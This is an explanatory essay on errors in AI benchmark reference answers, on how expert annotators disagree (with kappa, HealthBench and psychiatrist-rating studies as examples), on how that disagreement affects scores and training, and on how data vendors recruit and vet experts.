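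A conflict with the literature doesn't prove that an answer is wrong. The organizers deliberately accepted questions based on contributors' own experiments, on topics where published work may be outdated or missing. But that is hard to reconcile with their description of HLE's answers as "unambiguous and easily verifiable". An outsider can't easily check whether a recorded answer is true, even though a program can easily check whether a model's answer matches it.

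The organizers responded with another review, covering biology, chemistry and health, and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. Several reviewers looked at each question, and its author could answer their objections. If a single objection had been enough to count a question as faulty, the rate would have been 25%, much closer to FutureHouse's figure.

Either rule can be defended. Suppose three reviewers read each question and each wrongly objects to 5% of the sound ones. At least one would object to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of the sound questions, while two or more would object to fewer than 1%. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed an answer the others had doubted. But a lone objector may also be right, for example if only that reviewer knows that ampules are different from vials. Letting the author reply helps when the author knows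 something the reviewers don't, though authors also have a stake in keeping their questions. The organizers and FutureHouse weren't neutral either, since the benchmark's reputation was at risk and FutureHouse's agent lost a point whenever it contradicted a wrong reference answer. The true error rate for these subjects is probably between 18% and 29%.

The most extensive audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), came in February 2026 from Alibaba, whose Qwen team makes its own models. It covered all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists assessed the problem, the answer and the written solution separately, and several models attempted each question eight times. Alibaba's reviewers then weighed the evidence and passed 668 questions unchanged. For faulty questions that seemed repairable, two teams of specialists independently proposed corrections, models suggested others, and Alibaba's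 reviewers decided on the final version. They repaired 1,143 questions this way and left the remaining 689 as uncertain.

The 1,832 questions outside the 668 weren't necessarily wrong. Zhai and colleagues required positive evidence that a question was sound, so one with no known fault could still fail to qualify. They attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought they could settle what was correct, so many questions in engineering and the humanities remained uncertain. Some repairs changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect scores, or corrected a formatting error. Among the mathematics questions that had not passed unchanged, the reviewers judged about 60% of the recorded answers valid and 37% wrong.

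Even some of the corrections are debatable. In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. One question was what acceptance rate to expect if the same model does both jobs. The contributor's answer was slightly less than 1, because the two jobs use numerical routines on the chip that round differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. An engineer who had run the test might prefer the original answer, and the fault may be that the question didn't specify whether it was about the algorithm or the hardware.

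### What wrong answers do to scores

If a model is equally accurate on every question, its score depends on the label errors as follows:

measured score = (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *m*

Here *e* is the share of questions with a wrong reference answer, *a* is the model's true accuracy, and *m* is how often it gives the same wrong answer as the reference. If 18% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that is always right scores 82%, a loss of 18 points. A model that is right half of the time loses only 9 points, scoring 41%, if it never matches a wrong reference answer. Label errors therefore matter more as models improve. When HLE came out, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, and label errors could hardly have changed that.

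If 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health are wrong, a model could score above 82% in those subjects only by reproducing the experts' mistakes, perhaps because it had seen the public answers in training. The organizers estimate an error rate of 15.4% across the whole benchmark, which would put the overall limit at about 85%. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI call this limit the "noise ceiling" and plan a regularly corrected version of the benchmark for when models reach it.

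Zhai and colleagues ran models on the original and corrected versions to measure the effect. Most models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected version. GPT-5.2 rose from 33.4% to 43.3% overall, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on text-only questions whose wording or answer the reviewers had changed. A 38-point gain on those questions would raise the overall score by 10 points if they made up about a quarter of the set. Some of them had only minor changes of notation, so a quarter is an upper estimate of the share that had wrong answers.

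The corrections may also overstate the gain, because models helped propose them. An answer that several models agree on is more likely to be proposed as a correction, and similar models then earn points for giving it. Specialists made the final decisions, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

Label errors had also made models look more overconfident than they were. The Nature paper reported that most models stated high confidence in answers that HLE marked as wrong. On the questions with changed wording or answers, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections, partly because some of the confident answers marked wrong had been correct.

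### When the questions are used for training

The organizers made HLE for testing, but developers buy similar questions for training. Suppose a model attempts the ampule question 16 times and correctly answers each time that the contents should be used immediately. All 16 attempts score zero, so the model learns nothing. If the model instead answers "one hour" in one attempt, DeepSeek's formula gives that attempt a weight of about +3.9 and each of the 15 correct attempts about −0.26, so the model learns the contributor's mistake.

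The filter that let so many wrong answers into HLE would offer some protection here. It kept only questions on which models disagreed with the recorded answer, so a model would seldom give an incorrect recorded answer and be rewarded for it. At least at first, label errors in such a set would mostly waste compute. A developer that trained a model to imitate the contributors' written solutions would have no such protection, because the model would learn the mistakes directly.

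Researchers disagree about how much errors of this kind matter overall. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a small model to write short Python programs while deliberately corrupting the grader. For a random share *p* of the groups of attempts, they reversed every test result. Reversing the results turns each attempt's weight *A* into −*A*, so its average weight is

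(1 − *p*) × *A* + *p* × (−*A*) = (1 − 2*p*) × *A*

With 20% of groups reversed, the average weight still has the right sign and 60% of its normal size. The resulting model scored within one percentage point of one trained with accurate results, although statistical uncertainty allows for a loss of almost three points.

But Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a question came up, so over many rounds the correct verdicts outweighed the reversed ones. A wrong reference answer produces the same wrong verdict every time. Zhu and Kang (2026) studied these persistent errors in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Earlier researchers had reported that a model could learn mathematics almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked the data and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right.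 Once those were removed, training on wrong answers alone gave 8–10% lower accuracy than training on clean data. When 10% of the answers were wrong, accuracy was about 1.5% lower. The wrong answers came from the model being trained, which could easily reproduce them, so errors that models rarely make might do less damage.

They also tested mistakes that people had actually made, using BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions about databases with the queries that should answer them. One researcher reviewed each of 600 randomly chosen items and fixed any errors, then a second checked the result, and the two repeated this until the item passed. They changed 372 items, or 62%. Models trained on the original items were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

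At the error rates the audits found in HLE, these experiments suggest an average loss of perhaps a few percentage points. Even if the average loss is small, a model that had learned the one-hour rule could give the same bad advice to everyone who asked about ampules, including staff at a hospital pharmacy.

### Knowledge, incentives and a second check

Whether a reference answer is right depends on how well the writer knows the subject, whether the writer has reason to be accurate, and whether a second expert checks the answer. HLE's organizers recruited experts, but rewarded them for questions that models got wrong and gave reviewers a few minutes to catch mistakes. The programmers whose tests were used in SWE-bench Verified were also competent, but they had written the tests for a different purpose. GPQA gave writers a better incentive, because their bonuses depended partly on whether other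 specialists reached the same answer.

HLE-Verified covers the same questions, so it gives some idea of what slower checking can achieve. Two teams working separately are less likely to share a mistake than a contributor and a reviewer who starts from the contributor's solution. Yet Alibaba's specialists couldn't settle 689 questions, more than a quarter of the set. More time would help with a question like the one about ampules, where someone has to read the standard closely, but it would do little for an answer that rests on the contributor's unpublished experiment unless the contributor shared the evidence.

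At $150 an hour, Foody's example of an expert's pay, spending an hour checking each of the 13,000 questions that passed the first filter would have cost almost $2 million. But the organizers could have saved the slow check for the 2,500 finalists. Having two specialists each spend an hour on each question would then have cost $750,000, one and a half times the prize fund. For a developer paying $2,000 for a training task, the same two hours would add $300, or 15%, to the price.

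## What it means when experts disagree

Paying two specialists to check a task helps only if the developer knows what to do when their verdicts differ. One of them may have made a mistake, or the task may have left out information they needed. They may also want different things from a good answer, in which case more checking won't settle the disagreement. The developer can't tell from the verdicts alone which of these happened, so researchers usually start by measuring how much the specialists disagree.

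### Agreement beyond chance

Inter-rater agreement is easy to calculate, but judges who guess also agree some of the time. The professionals who graded work for GDPval agreed in 71% of cases, for example, which could be good or poor depending on how often guesses would have matched. Kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

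Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. As *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains, kappa compares the judges' agreement beyond chance with the maximum possible. Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement no better than chance gives 0, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative value.

Suppose two pharmacists each mark 100 replies about drug interactions as safe or unsafe, and they agree on 86. If each marks half the replies safe, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.72. If each marks 90 replies safe, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.22. In the second case, both mark 83 replies safe and 3 unsafe, and they disagree on the other 14. They therefore agree on only 3 of the 17 replies that at least one of them marked unsafe.

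The correction depends on what "chance" means. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* gives several definitions, and in one, each judge tosses a fair coin. Chance agreement is then always 50%, and both pairs of pharmacists score 0.72. Kappa figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare, especially when one study had far more safe replies than the other.

Good agreement can also look mediocre when most answers fall into one category. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had clinicians judge simulated conversations between teenagers and chatbots against safety criteria, then compared a model's verdicts with the clinicians' majority. The model matched the majority on 91% of items, but Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two judges, was only 0.63. Most criteria didn't apply to most conversations, so two judges who answered "does not apply"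 by habit would have agreed very often.

Even a perfect kappa doesn't show that the judges are right. Two pharmacists who learned from the same outdated textbook would agree with each other and make the same mistakes. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), four models judged how safely chatbots had responded to simulated users, some of them suicidal. Each model judged the same conversations five times and gave almost identical verdicts each time (alphas of 0.92 to 0.98). Yet the models missed 15% to 23% of the responses that most clinicians considered potentially very harmful.

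### Physicians' verdicts on HealthBench

HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025, provides an unusually large record of experts judging the same answers. OpenAI had 262 physicians write 48,562 criteria for scoring replies in 5,000 health conversations. To test whether a model could apply such criteria as physicians would, it also had physicians decide whether individual replies met 34 criteria that recur across many conversations.

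*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. It counts each pairing of a reply with a criterion as one case, which gives 29,511 cases, 94% of them judged by exactly two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two physicians guessing at that rate would have agreed on about 65% of cases. The actual agreement of 77.5% therefore corresponds to a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of roughly 0.36.

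To find out where the variation comes from, Borgohain and Mariathas counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0 and broke each verdict into parts:

verdict = overall average + physician's leniency + how easy the criterion is to meet + remainder

Differences in leniency between physicians explain 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and differences between criteria explain 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% is specific to the individual case. Hardly any physician was consistently strict or lenient, so a developer would gain little by removing the strict ones. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the share of split cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

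They treat the 81.8% mainly as a sign that physicians disagree about particular cases. But their model has no term for the reply, so the 81.8% also includes differences in quality, where one reply meets a criterion and another plainly doesn't. As a rough estimate, the kappa of 0.36 implies that about 36% of the variance is common to physicians judging the same case. The criterion accounts for 16 points of that, which leaves about 20 for differences between replies. Disagreement about the same reply, apart from differences in how lenient physicians are overall, would then make up about 60% of the variance rather than 82%.

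Some of this disagreement may arise because individual experts are inconsistent. No physician in the data judged the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reviewed the same breast biopsies twice. For biopsies with borderline abnormalities, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Missing information had the clearest effect on disagreement. In a separate step, physicians had decided as a group how to label many of the conversations according to what was uncertain about them. Physicians later split on 13.2% of cases where nothing was uncertain, and on 28.0% where the user had left out context or phrased something ambiguously, an odds ratio of 2.55. Where the only uncertainty was medical, because the evidence was unsettled, they split on 13.4%, practically the same as with no uncertainty.

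Experts may disagree about a reply because the conversation lacks context. If a patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe for her knee pain and doesn't list her medicines, one physician may accept a reply with general warnings, while another may insist that it include a question about blood thinners. They are more likely to agree if she mentions that she takes warfarin. A developer could therefore avoid some disagreements by writing conversations with more detail, but real patients leave things out, and a model has to learn to ask about them.

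This result is limited because the labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most splits would remain. The groups of conversations may also have been judged on different criteria. Physicians disagreed most about criteria on seeking context (30.0%) and least about criteria on hedging (19.2%), and a conversation with missing context is more likely to be judged on seeking context. This might also help explain why medical uncertainty made no difference, because physicians can agree that a reply should admit the evidence is unsettled even if they would choose different treatments.

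A developer would also like to know which cases need a second opinion before paying for one. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict this from features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion. Given one disputed and one undisputed case, their best model using such features would pick the disputed one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that used the meaning of the text did no better than guessing.

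### Why the specialty result is weak

Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagree less when they judge cases in their own specialty. This is weak evidence that a developer can use doctors of any specialty, because the data don't include the physicians' specialties and the researchers had to guess them. A model assigned a specialty to each conversation, and the researchers then gave each physician the most common specialty among the other cases he or she had judged. On average, that specialty made up only 42% of a physician's cases. Family and internal medicine together covered 41% of the conversations, so a cardiologist who judged whatever came up could easily be labeled a family doctor.

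Wrong labels can hide real differences. Suppose that physicians disagree on 18% of cases within their specialty and 24% of cases outside it. If only 60% of the cases labeled as matching a physician's specialty really do, and 30% of those labeled as mismatches are really matches, the measured rates will be 20.4% and 22.2%, a gap of less than two points instead of six. Borgohain and Mariathas say that a true effect could have gone undetected.

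Even with correct labels, the test would measure the wrong thing for a developer deciding whom to hire. A haematologist who knows the latest guidance on warfarin may disagree with a general physician because she is right, and the split rate records the disagreement but not that her answer was better. The study also compares physicians only with other physicians, so it can't show whether a nurse or a careful layperson could have applied the same criteria.

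### Psychiatrists with different standards

On HealthBench, individual physicians had little consistent influence on the verdicts. In mental health, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* that individual experts did consistently influence the ratings. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis, heavy drinking and ADHD, and had four models from 2024 and 2025 answer each one. Three psychiatrists then rated all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and the likelihood of harm. Before starting, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and comparing practice ratings. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for up to an hour.

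The study's main statistic is the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the replies. For a single psychiatrist's ratings, it ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 depending on the factor. Researchers conventionally call anything below 0.40 poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the range to 0.223–0.556. The correlations may be low partly because the replies were similar in quality, so even small disagreements between raters would account for most of the variation.

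Agreement was lowest on "boundaries", meaning how clearly the reply explained an AI's limits and when to seek professional help. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which means the raters agreed less than expected by chance. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Rater A gave 170 replies a 4, and Rater C gave 163 of those a 2. Rater C said in the interview that a reply had to remind users explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional to get a high mark. Rater A accepted a reply if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

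Jafari and colleagues trace such gaps to the raters' different clinical philosophies. Rater A looked first for anything that could hurt someone. Rater B cared most about whether a reply would keep the user engaged and lead to treatment, and Rater C cared most about the user's culture and circumstances. The researchers conclude that training could not have made the three agree unless it persuaded someone to abandon a defensible view.

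The wording of the scale may explain some of the disagreement. A reply rated 2 has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, while a reply rated 4 clearly states the AI's role and recommends professional care when needed. A reply that refers the user to a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits half of each description. If the psychiatrists had judged separately whether the reply stated the AI's role and whether it recommended care, they might well have agreed on both. They would still have disagreed about how much each one mattered, but the researchers would have known what the dispute was about.

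The paper's account of Rater C as the strictest judge throughout also has a problem. On the published scale for severity of harm, 5 means no foreseeable harm, yet the paper interprets Rater C's average of 4.73 as a sign that this psychiatrist saw the most danger. If the psychiatrists used that scale, Rater C considered the replies very safe and still found their boundaries inadequate, which is coherent but isn't the position the paper describes. And because only one psychiatrist represented each philosophy, nobody can tell how much of the pattern comes from the philosophy and how much from the person.

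Jafari and colleagues also stress that the psychiatrists disagreed most about the most dangerous subjects. On a five-point scale, the psychiatrists' ratings differed from their average by 0.602 points for replies that might reinforce hallucinations, 0.598 for replies that might support suicidal thoughts, and 0.461 for replies about ADHD. The pattern is worrying, but the gap between ADHD and the two more dangerous subjects is about a seventh of a point.

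Other studies in the same field have found much better agreement, mostly by asking narrower questions. In Bentley and colleagues' study, six clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked at least one clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts, and their answers determined the ratings. Alpha was 0.77, although at least one of the three clinicians involved dissented on a quarter of the ratings. The most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the rubric, and received training and regular feedback. The result shows that clinicians can learn to apply one company's standard, but not that clinicians elsewhere would accept it.

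The three psychiatrists in *Beyond the Flag* (2026) had an even narrower task, grading the suicide risk in a post on a four-level scale. Their weighted kappas, which penalize large disagreements more than small ones, were between 0.94 and 0.96. They graded only 20 posts together, so the exact figures mean little, but their grades never differed by more than one level. Psychiatrists apparently agree more easily on a person's suicide risk than on how a chatbot should respond.

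### What a verdict is for

Whether a developer should try to get rid of a disagreement depends on why it asked for verdicts. Coyne distinguishes between annotators who extend the designers' judgement, those who supply evidence, and those who have authority to decide.

In one message Jafari and colleagues wrote, a user reports drinking more, hangovers that affect work, and a wife who wants a change. Suppose the model suggests ways to cut down and recommends seeing a doctor, but never says that it is an AI. Based on the interviews, Rater A might give this reply a 4 for boundaries and Rater C a 2. The two psychiatrists' average would be 3, which the scale defines as a partial disclaimer combined with advice that is slightly too directive. That definition doesn't fit this reply, which has no disclaimer.

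If the psychiatrists are there to extend the designers' judgement, the developer can settle the dispute by checking its own policy. If the policy requires a reminder whenever a user asks about their health, Rater C is right, and the developer should correct Rater A's score instead of averaging it in. This takes hardly any expertise, because a general annotator who has read the policy can see whether the reminder is there. If the policy doesn't cover a dispute, the designers have found a question they still need to decide.

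A developer who treats the verdicts as evidence has to say which question they help answer. The question might be whether a reminder makes people more likely to see a doctor. A researcher who had tested disclaimers on chatbot users would be better qualified to answer that than a psychiatrist who knows a great deal about people who drink. Clinical training matters a great deal for another point in the same reply. Heavy drinkers who stop suddenly can suffer dangerous withdrawal symptoms, so someone who has treated such patients should check that the advice allows for this.

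A question of fact has a right answer, so a developer can combine experts' verdicts by vote or average, as long as their errors are independent. If one expert may know something the others don't, they should exchange reasons first. Jafari and colleagues warn that long discussions can produce conformity, so it is safer to record each verdict before the discussion. If the experts still can't agree, their disagreement shows that the evidence is uncertain, and a reference answer that omits this would be misleading.

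The third possibility is that the dispute is about what a chatbot owes its users, and that the public should decide. A psychiatrist then has no more say than anyone else. The developer needs a random or representative sample of people, and Coyne adds that the developer must have agreed to accept their decision. Removing participants because they disagree with the researchers, or with each other, would defeat the purpose. A majority vote is the usual method, but people with drinking problems have more at stake than most voters. Coyne thinks that deciding whether their votes should count for more requires a moral argument.

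Coyne recommends collecting different kinds of judgement separately instead of asking for one overall score. He would have evidence settle the right dose of a drug, the model's designers decide its tone, and the public decide its stance on political controversies. He admits that somebody still has to decide how much each part counts. Unclear instructions make this harder. An annotator judging whether a reply is "harmless" could reasonably apply company policy, medical knowledge or personal values, and some of the disagreement in existing datasets probably comes from annotators choosing different standards.

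He also warns developers against attributing their own decisions to experts or the public. A company might select psychiatrists who agree with its policy, then say that psychiatrists approved its chatbot's behaviour. For the reminder about being an AI, treating the annotators as an extension of the designers at least makes it obvious who is responsible, but it doesn't ensure that the policy is good.

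### Keeping the split

Jafari and colleagues would rather preserve experts' disagreements than average their ratings. They suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start rating, and storing each rating with that approach. A crisis line could then give more weight to ratings from clinicians whose priorities match its work, and a developer could send the most disputed kinds of conversation to a person.

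A model can lose a split among annotators even when its training data preserves it. Suppose that two-thirds of annotators prefer a reply with a reminder and one-third prefer the same reply without it. A reward model that fits these choices exactly will score the reply with the reminder 0.69 higher, because σ(0.69) is two-thirds. The next stage of training rewards the language model for high scores, so unless something prevents it, the language model will learn to include the reminder almost every time, even though the reward model's scores still reflect the split. To preserve the minority's view in the replies, a developer would have to let the behaviour depend on something, such as the user's situation or a setting that users can change.

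Asking people to pick a single favourite, the usual way of collecting preferences, can make disagreement look sharper than it is. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 people in Malaysia instead said whether each of three replies to a question was acceptable, with three people judging each of 107 questions. On 79% of the questions, at least two replies each won majority approval, so training on a single winner would have discarded a reply that most judges accepted. For example, Malaysians can reasonably date their country's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

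The 79% is weaker evidence of different cultural perspectives than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all replies, and if each had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of questions would still have had two or more replies with majority support. Their written reasons are better evidence, because some participants explained a particular local or practical point of view. It is still useful for developers to know that judges who pick different favourites may both be happy with either reply.

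### Preferences that may not exist

Preserving a disagreement in the data is worthwhile only if the people who disagree hold the views recorded for them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that they often don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that some give nearly random answers when asked again months later. People also form opinions on the spot, based on whatever the question's wording brings to mind.

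Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in two public datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the model offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to the same request in different words. These are extreme examples. On three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, an annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

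The inconsistent annotators also tended to give lower harm ratings. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed them, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select for strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether the filtering improves the reward model. They also point out that consistency doesn't show whether people understand a question in the same way. For example, an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" can still give the same ratings each time.

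These annotators weren't experts, and a physician probably has firmer views about drug interactions than most people have about a greeting. In Ghafouri and colleagues' data, 25 of 44 conflicting ratings of identical exchanges concerned content such as greetings, which gave people little to judge. But the researchers also expect unstable answers to unfamiliar questions and questions about values, as earlier research on human judgement has found. What an AI should say about its own limits is an unfamiliar question and also one about values. Neither Jafari and colleagues' study nor the HealthBench data can rule out such instability, because no expert in either judged the same item twice.

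A developer could test each expert's consistency by repeating one item in twenty a few weeks later, which would add about 5% to the cost of the ratings. If Rater C gave the reply about drinking a 2 both times, the developer would know that the score reflected a settled standard and could decide whether to adopt it. If the score changed to a 4, there would be no clinical philosophy to preserve, though averaging several ratings might help with a question of fact.

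## How experts are found and how their expertise is tested

Asking an expert the same question twice shows whether her standard is stable, but a confident impostor's standard can be stable too. A developer looking for pharmacists usually has nobody on staff who could tell a good pharmacist from one who only sounds competent. Socrates raises the same problem in Plato's dialogue *Charmides* when he asks whether someone can tell a real doctor from a person who merely claims to be one.

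### Judging experts without being one

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the problem of how novices can judge experts its modern form in *Experts* (2001). He defines an expert as someone who holds many true beliefs about a field, far more than most people do, and has the skill to apply them to new questions. A novice doesn't trust his own opinions about the field enough to test an expert against them, so he has to use indirect evidence. Goldman discusses five kinds, all of which buyers of training data use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who know the field (including credentials), signs of bias, and past record.

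A novice can't check most of what an expert says in an argument. Suppose two pharmacists disagree about whether a reply to a patient on warfarin should mention the risk from regular paracetamol. A researcher can't assess what either says about clotting. But if Pharmacist A answers every objection and Pharmacist B leaves several unanswered, the researcher has some reason to think that A knows more. Goldman warns against relying on speed and polish, which well-coached witnesses also have. OpenAI used this kind of evidence for GDPval, its benchmark of professional work, by having graders write detailed justifications for their choices. A job interview gives weaker evidence, because nobody in it raises the objections that another pharmacist would.

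Agreement is the evidence that developers pay for most often, and Goldman works out when it is worth anything. Let *H* be the claim that a reference answer is right, and suppose that experts X and Y both endorse it. How strongly this supports *H* depends on the product of two ratios:

[P(X endorses | *H*) / P(X endorses | not *H*)] × [P(Y endorses | *H*, X endorses) / P(Y endorses | not *H*, X endorses)]

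Suppose a pharmacist endorses 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. She is three times as likely to endorse a right answer as a wrong one, so her endorsement raises a 50% chance that an answer is right to 75%. If a second, equally good pharmacist independently endorses it too, the chance rises to 90%. If he always copies her, or goes along with her 80% of the time whether or not she is right, his endorsement adds no information and the chance stays at 75%. A reviewer who skims her solution and catches some errors might endorse 90% of the right answers she has passed and 60% of the wrong ones. That reviewer's endorsement would raise the chance from 75% to 82%.

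Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about opinions that depend on each other is not true in general. For example, a reviewer might copy only colleagues she has good reason to trust, so her copying carries information. The second ratio still gives the right result here, because she is more likely to agree when the answer is right. A developer therefore needs to know both the second expert's verdict and how the expert reached it.

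Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. Established members of a profession award them to people who have mastered what the profession considers basic, so a licence is only as reliable as the profession's own knowledge. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of credentialed mental health professionals was scientifically very much in doubt. A pharmacist's licence is better evidence of expertise than those credentials, but it is awarded for knowledge of drugs and doesn't show that the holder can write rubrics.

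Information about bias is often easier for an outsider to get. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A data buyer can check whether its own payments create similar pressure, for example by rewarding questions that models get wrong. Annotators may also have their own interests. A professional who fears that a model will take her job has a reason to mark down its work, if she can recognise it.

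Goldman thinks a past record may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly predicts such things correctly must know something that others don't. An engineer whose patches keep passing new tests can build this kind of record. This is harder for a pharmacist, because the harm from bad advice may take months to appear and nobody reports it back to the company that bought her rubric. Developers instead use the share of her earlier work that passed review, which depends on how good the reviewers were.

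The problem becomes easier once the developer has one specialist it trusts. A trusted pharmacist, for example, can use her own knowledge to test candidates, and those who pass can test others. Goldman finds this hopeful because a few verified experts can vouch for many more. But a poor first choice can affect everyone hired afterwards.

### GDPval's recruitment and review

*GDPval* documents its recruitment of experts unusually well. OpenAI wanted tasks from 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and property brokers, and its researchers had worked in few of them. Applicants needed at least four years in the occupation and a strong résumé, and they had to complete a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants as task writers. The task writers had 14 years' experience on average, and each occupation had at least five qualified people.

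OpenAI checked whether people with such records wrote good tasks. Its researchers first read every task, picked the people who consistently did well and trained them as reviewers. The most skilled became lead reviewers, who looked for more reviewers and mentored them, while the researchers continued to check samples of the work. This resembles Goldman's picture of experts who vouch for other experts, except that AI researchers chose the first reviewers. Those researchers could see whether a nursing task was complete and clearly written, but they were poorly placed to judge whether the care it described was sound.

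Later stages partly made up for this. OpenAI first had a generalist check that each task met the project's requirements, which took no professional training. Someone from the occupation then judged whether the task was typical of the work and whether a colleague could complete it with the files provided. A third reviewer worked with the writer to revise the task until it was good enough. Each of the 1,320 tasks received at least three human reviews, and the average was five. The reviews were not independent, because the writer revised the task after each round and most reviewers came from the same pool as the writers. They are therefore better suited to improving a task than to estimating how often tasks are wrong.

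To compare models with people, OpenAI recruited additional professionals and showed them pieces of work without saying who or what had produced them. Each model made three attempts at each of 220 tasks, and three people graded every attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, which would take one person about a year of full-time work at a little over an hour each. The blinding was imperfect because Claude's responses tended to be in the first person and Grok's sometimes included its name. A grader who wanted to favor the human could therefore sometimes have guessed which work was the human's.

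The 71% agreement figure also slightly overstates how often graders agreed. OpenAI scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and calculated agreement as 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores. If one grader chose a win and another a tie, that counted as half an agreement. Graders who picked among the three scores at random would reach 56% on this measure. Experienced people in an occupation evidently don't share a single standard for good work, although averaging nine comparisons gives a steadier result for a model than any one verdict.

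OpenAI also asked other professionals to review tasks on which GPT-5 had lost. In about 23% of the ratings, they thought the model's work was better. In roughly 3%, they judged it catastrophic, meaning it would have been harmful or dangerously wrong in real use. Because they reviewed only GPT-5's losses, they could not find cases where the first grader had wrongly preferred the model, and those mistakes could be more dangerous.

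### Buying expertise from a marketplace

Instead of running such a process themselves, most developers buy from companies such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) says these companies present themselves as something like Uber for people who train AI. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives valuations of $25 billion for Surge AI and $10 billion for Mercor, and says Mercor pays cooks and osteopaths, among others. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees, and Surge AI advertises its Supreme Court litigators. A buyer can't tell from such claims which of the people who have signed up will write a particular rubric.

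The best account of how the work is done is Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), published by The Verge and New York Magazine and based on interviews with more than 30 workers. One of them, whom Dzieza calls Katya, first reached Mercor's site through an advertisement for copywriting jobs, and left. When she was later invited to apply, she looked up the company and did so, knowing that the work was to produce training data. An AI interviewer called Melvin questioned her on camera, and its questions seemed to draw on her résumé. Mercor adapts the interview to the applicant's field, according to Fortune (2026). A few weeks after the interview, Mercor offered Katya a job on condition that she sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software.

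AI interviews cost so little that companies have no reason to limit how many they hold, and they can cover specialties that no recruiter understands. But they mostly collect the weakest form of Goldman's first kind of evidence, a fluent performance with no informed opponent. An applicant could fake that fluency by using a chatbot on another screen. A background check can catch an invented job or degree, but it can't establish that the person who passed it is the one doing the work three weeks later, or that a real lawyer has handled the kind of case the task is about.

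Advertised pay varies widely by field. In October, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report of hourly offers of up to $400 for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer. In January of that year, Fortune had found Mercor listings from $10 for bilingual speakers to $150 for finance experts. The differences mostly follow what people could earn elsewhere, so a high rate shows that a skill is scarce but not that the person has it.

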